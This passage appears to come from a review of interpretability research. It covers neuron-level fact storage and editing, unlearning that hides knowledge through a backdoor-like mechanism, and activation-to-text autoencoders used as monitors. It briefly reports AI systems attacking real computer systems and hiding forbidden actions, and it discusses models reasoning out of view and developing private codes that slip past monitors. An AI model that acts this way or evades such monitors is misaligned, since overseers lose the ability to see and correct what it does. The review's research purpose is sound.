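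For the Space Needle, this would mean that no single neuron links the building to Seattle. Some neurons might add "Seattle" directly, while others might add related ideas such as the state of Washington. Removing any one would lower the score for "Seattle" a little, but the others would usually keep it the top prediction. Chughtai and colleagues had found the same kind of addition among attention heads and MLP layers. This additive pattern also fits the early results on knowledge neurons, where zeroing a few neurons weakened a fact without erasing it.

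Some of the relatedness is expected, because a neuron whose removal makes "Seattle" less likely must have been adding something that favours "Seattle". Its output will therefore often look related to the answer when a researcher reads it with the J-lens. Neurons for intermediate concepts are better evidence that the paths are real, because the selection does not guarantee that they will be recognisable.

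Knowing what these neurons represent also doesn't fully explain recall. A list of neurons that represent basketball wouldn't have shown Nanda and colleagues how early neurons combine the parts of an athlete's name to find the right sport.

The John neuron suggests why it's hard to change one fact without affecting others. Each column of the matrix that ROME edits is the vector one neuron writes. Rewriting the John neuron's column to give the Gospel a new author would also change what the neuron adds when someone asks about password cracking. ROME reduces this problem by spreading its change over many columns in a pattern that fits the subject, but those columns still belong to neurons that are also used for other facts.

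### Unlearning that hides knowledge

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for practical safety work. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, with no extra training. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods.

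They also examined unlearning, the attempt to remove a whole body of dangerous knowledge from a model by changing its weights. They took published models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalised beyond its training text, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears, in this case presumably the dangerous subject itself.

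This is a more serious failure than a fact edit that doesn't generalise, because unlearning is meant to stop anyone from getting the knowledge back. Other researchers had already recovered supposedly erased knowledge with new prompts or further training, and the comparison of neurons helps explain how. Youssef and colleagues found something similar for ROME, whose edits leave enough of the old weights in place for someone to restore the original answer.

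### Models trained to have sparse circuits

Researchers can train a model to have readable parts instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues mention this as a third option besides neurons and learned features. They cite 2025 work by Gao and colleagues, who trained models directly to have sparse circuits.

From their experiments with one active neuron at a time, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that changes to the architecture could never make a language model fully monosemantic. Their argument is about how many neurons are active, so it doesn't rule out the benefits of limiting the connections between them. A circuit with few connections is easier to trace even if some of its neurons have two functions. But studying a specially trained model doesn't directly explain the models that companies have already released, whereas neurons and learned features can be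 studied in those models themselves.

### From full explanations to safety tools

During this dispute, the largest interpretability teams were losing interest in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, choosing those best suited to its skills and judging progress by empirical results.

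Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

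A full list of neurons or features would be a slow way to answer that question. The team has had more success translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, receives the residual stream h from one token at one layer and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

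‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The text therefore takes the place of the list of features in a sparse autoencoder. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. The explanations still contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

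The method has helped diagnose a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

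These tools rely on what researchers learned from studying components, although they do not explain a model part by part. A verbaliser can work from a single vector because the residual stream at one position collects what all the earlier layers have added there. Steering with a neuron's output depends on the same additive structure, and on Geva and colleagues' description of neurons as pairs of keys and values. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations using attribution graphs and interventions on activations, as earlier researchers had done when tracing circuits.

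In one such check, Claude had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activations at the end of that line suggested the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time. They suggest this may be because the plan matters most at a different layer from the one they changed, or is spread over several tokens.
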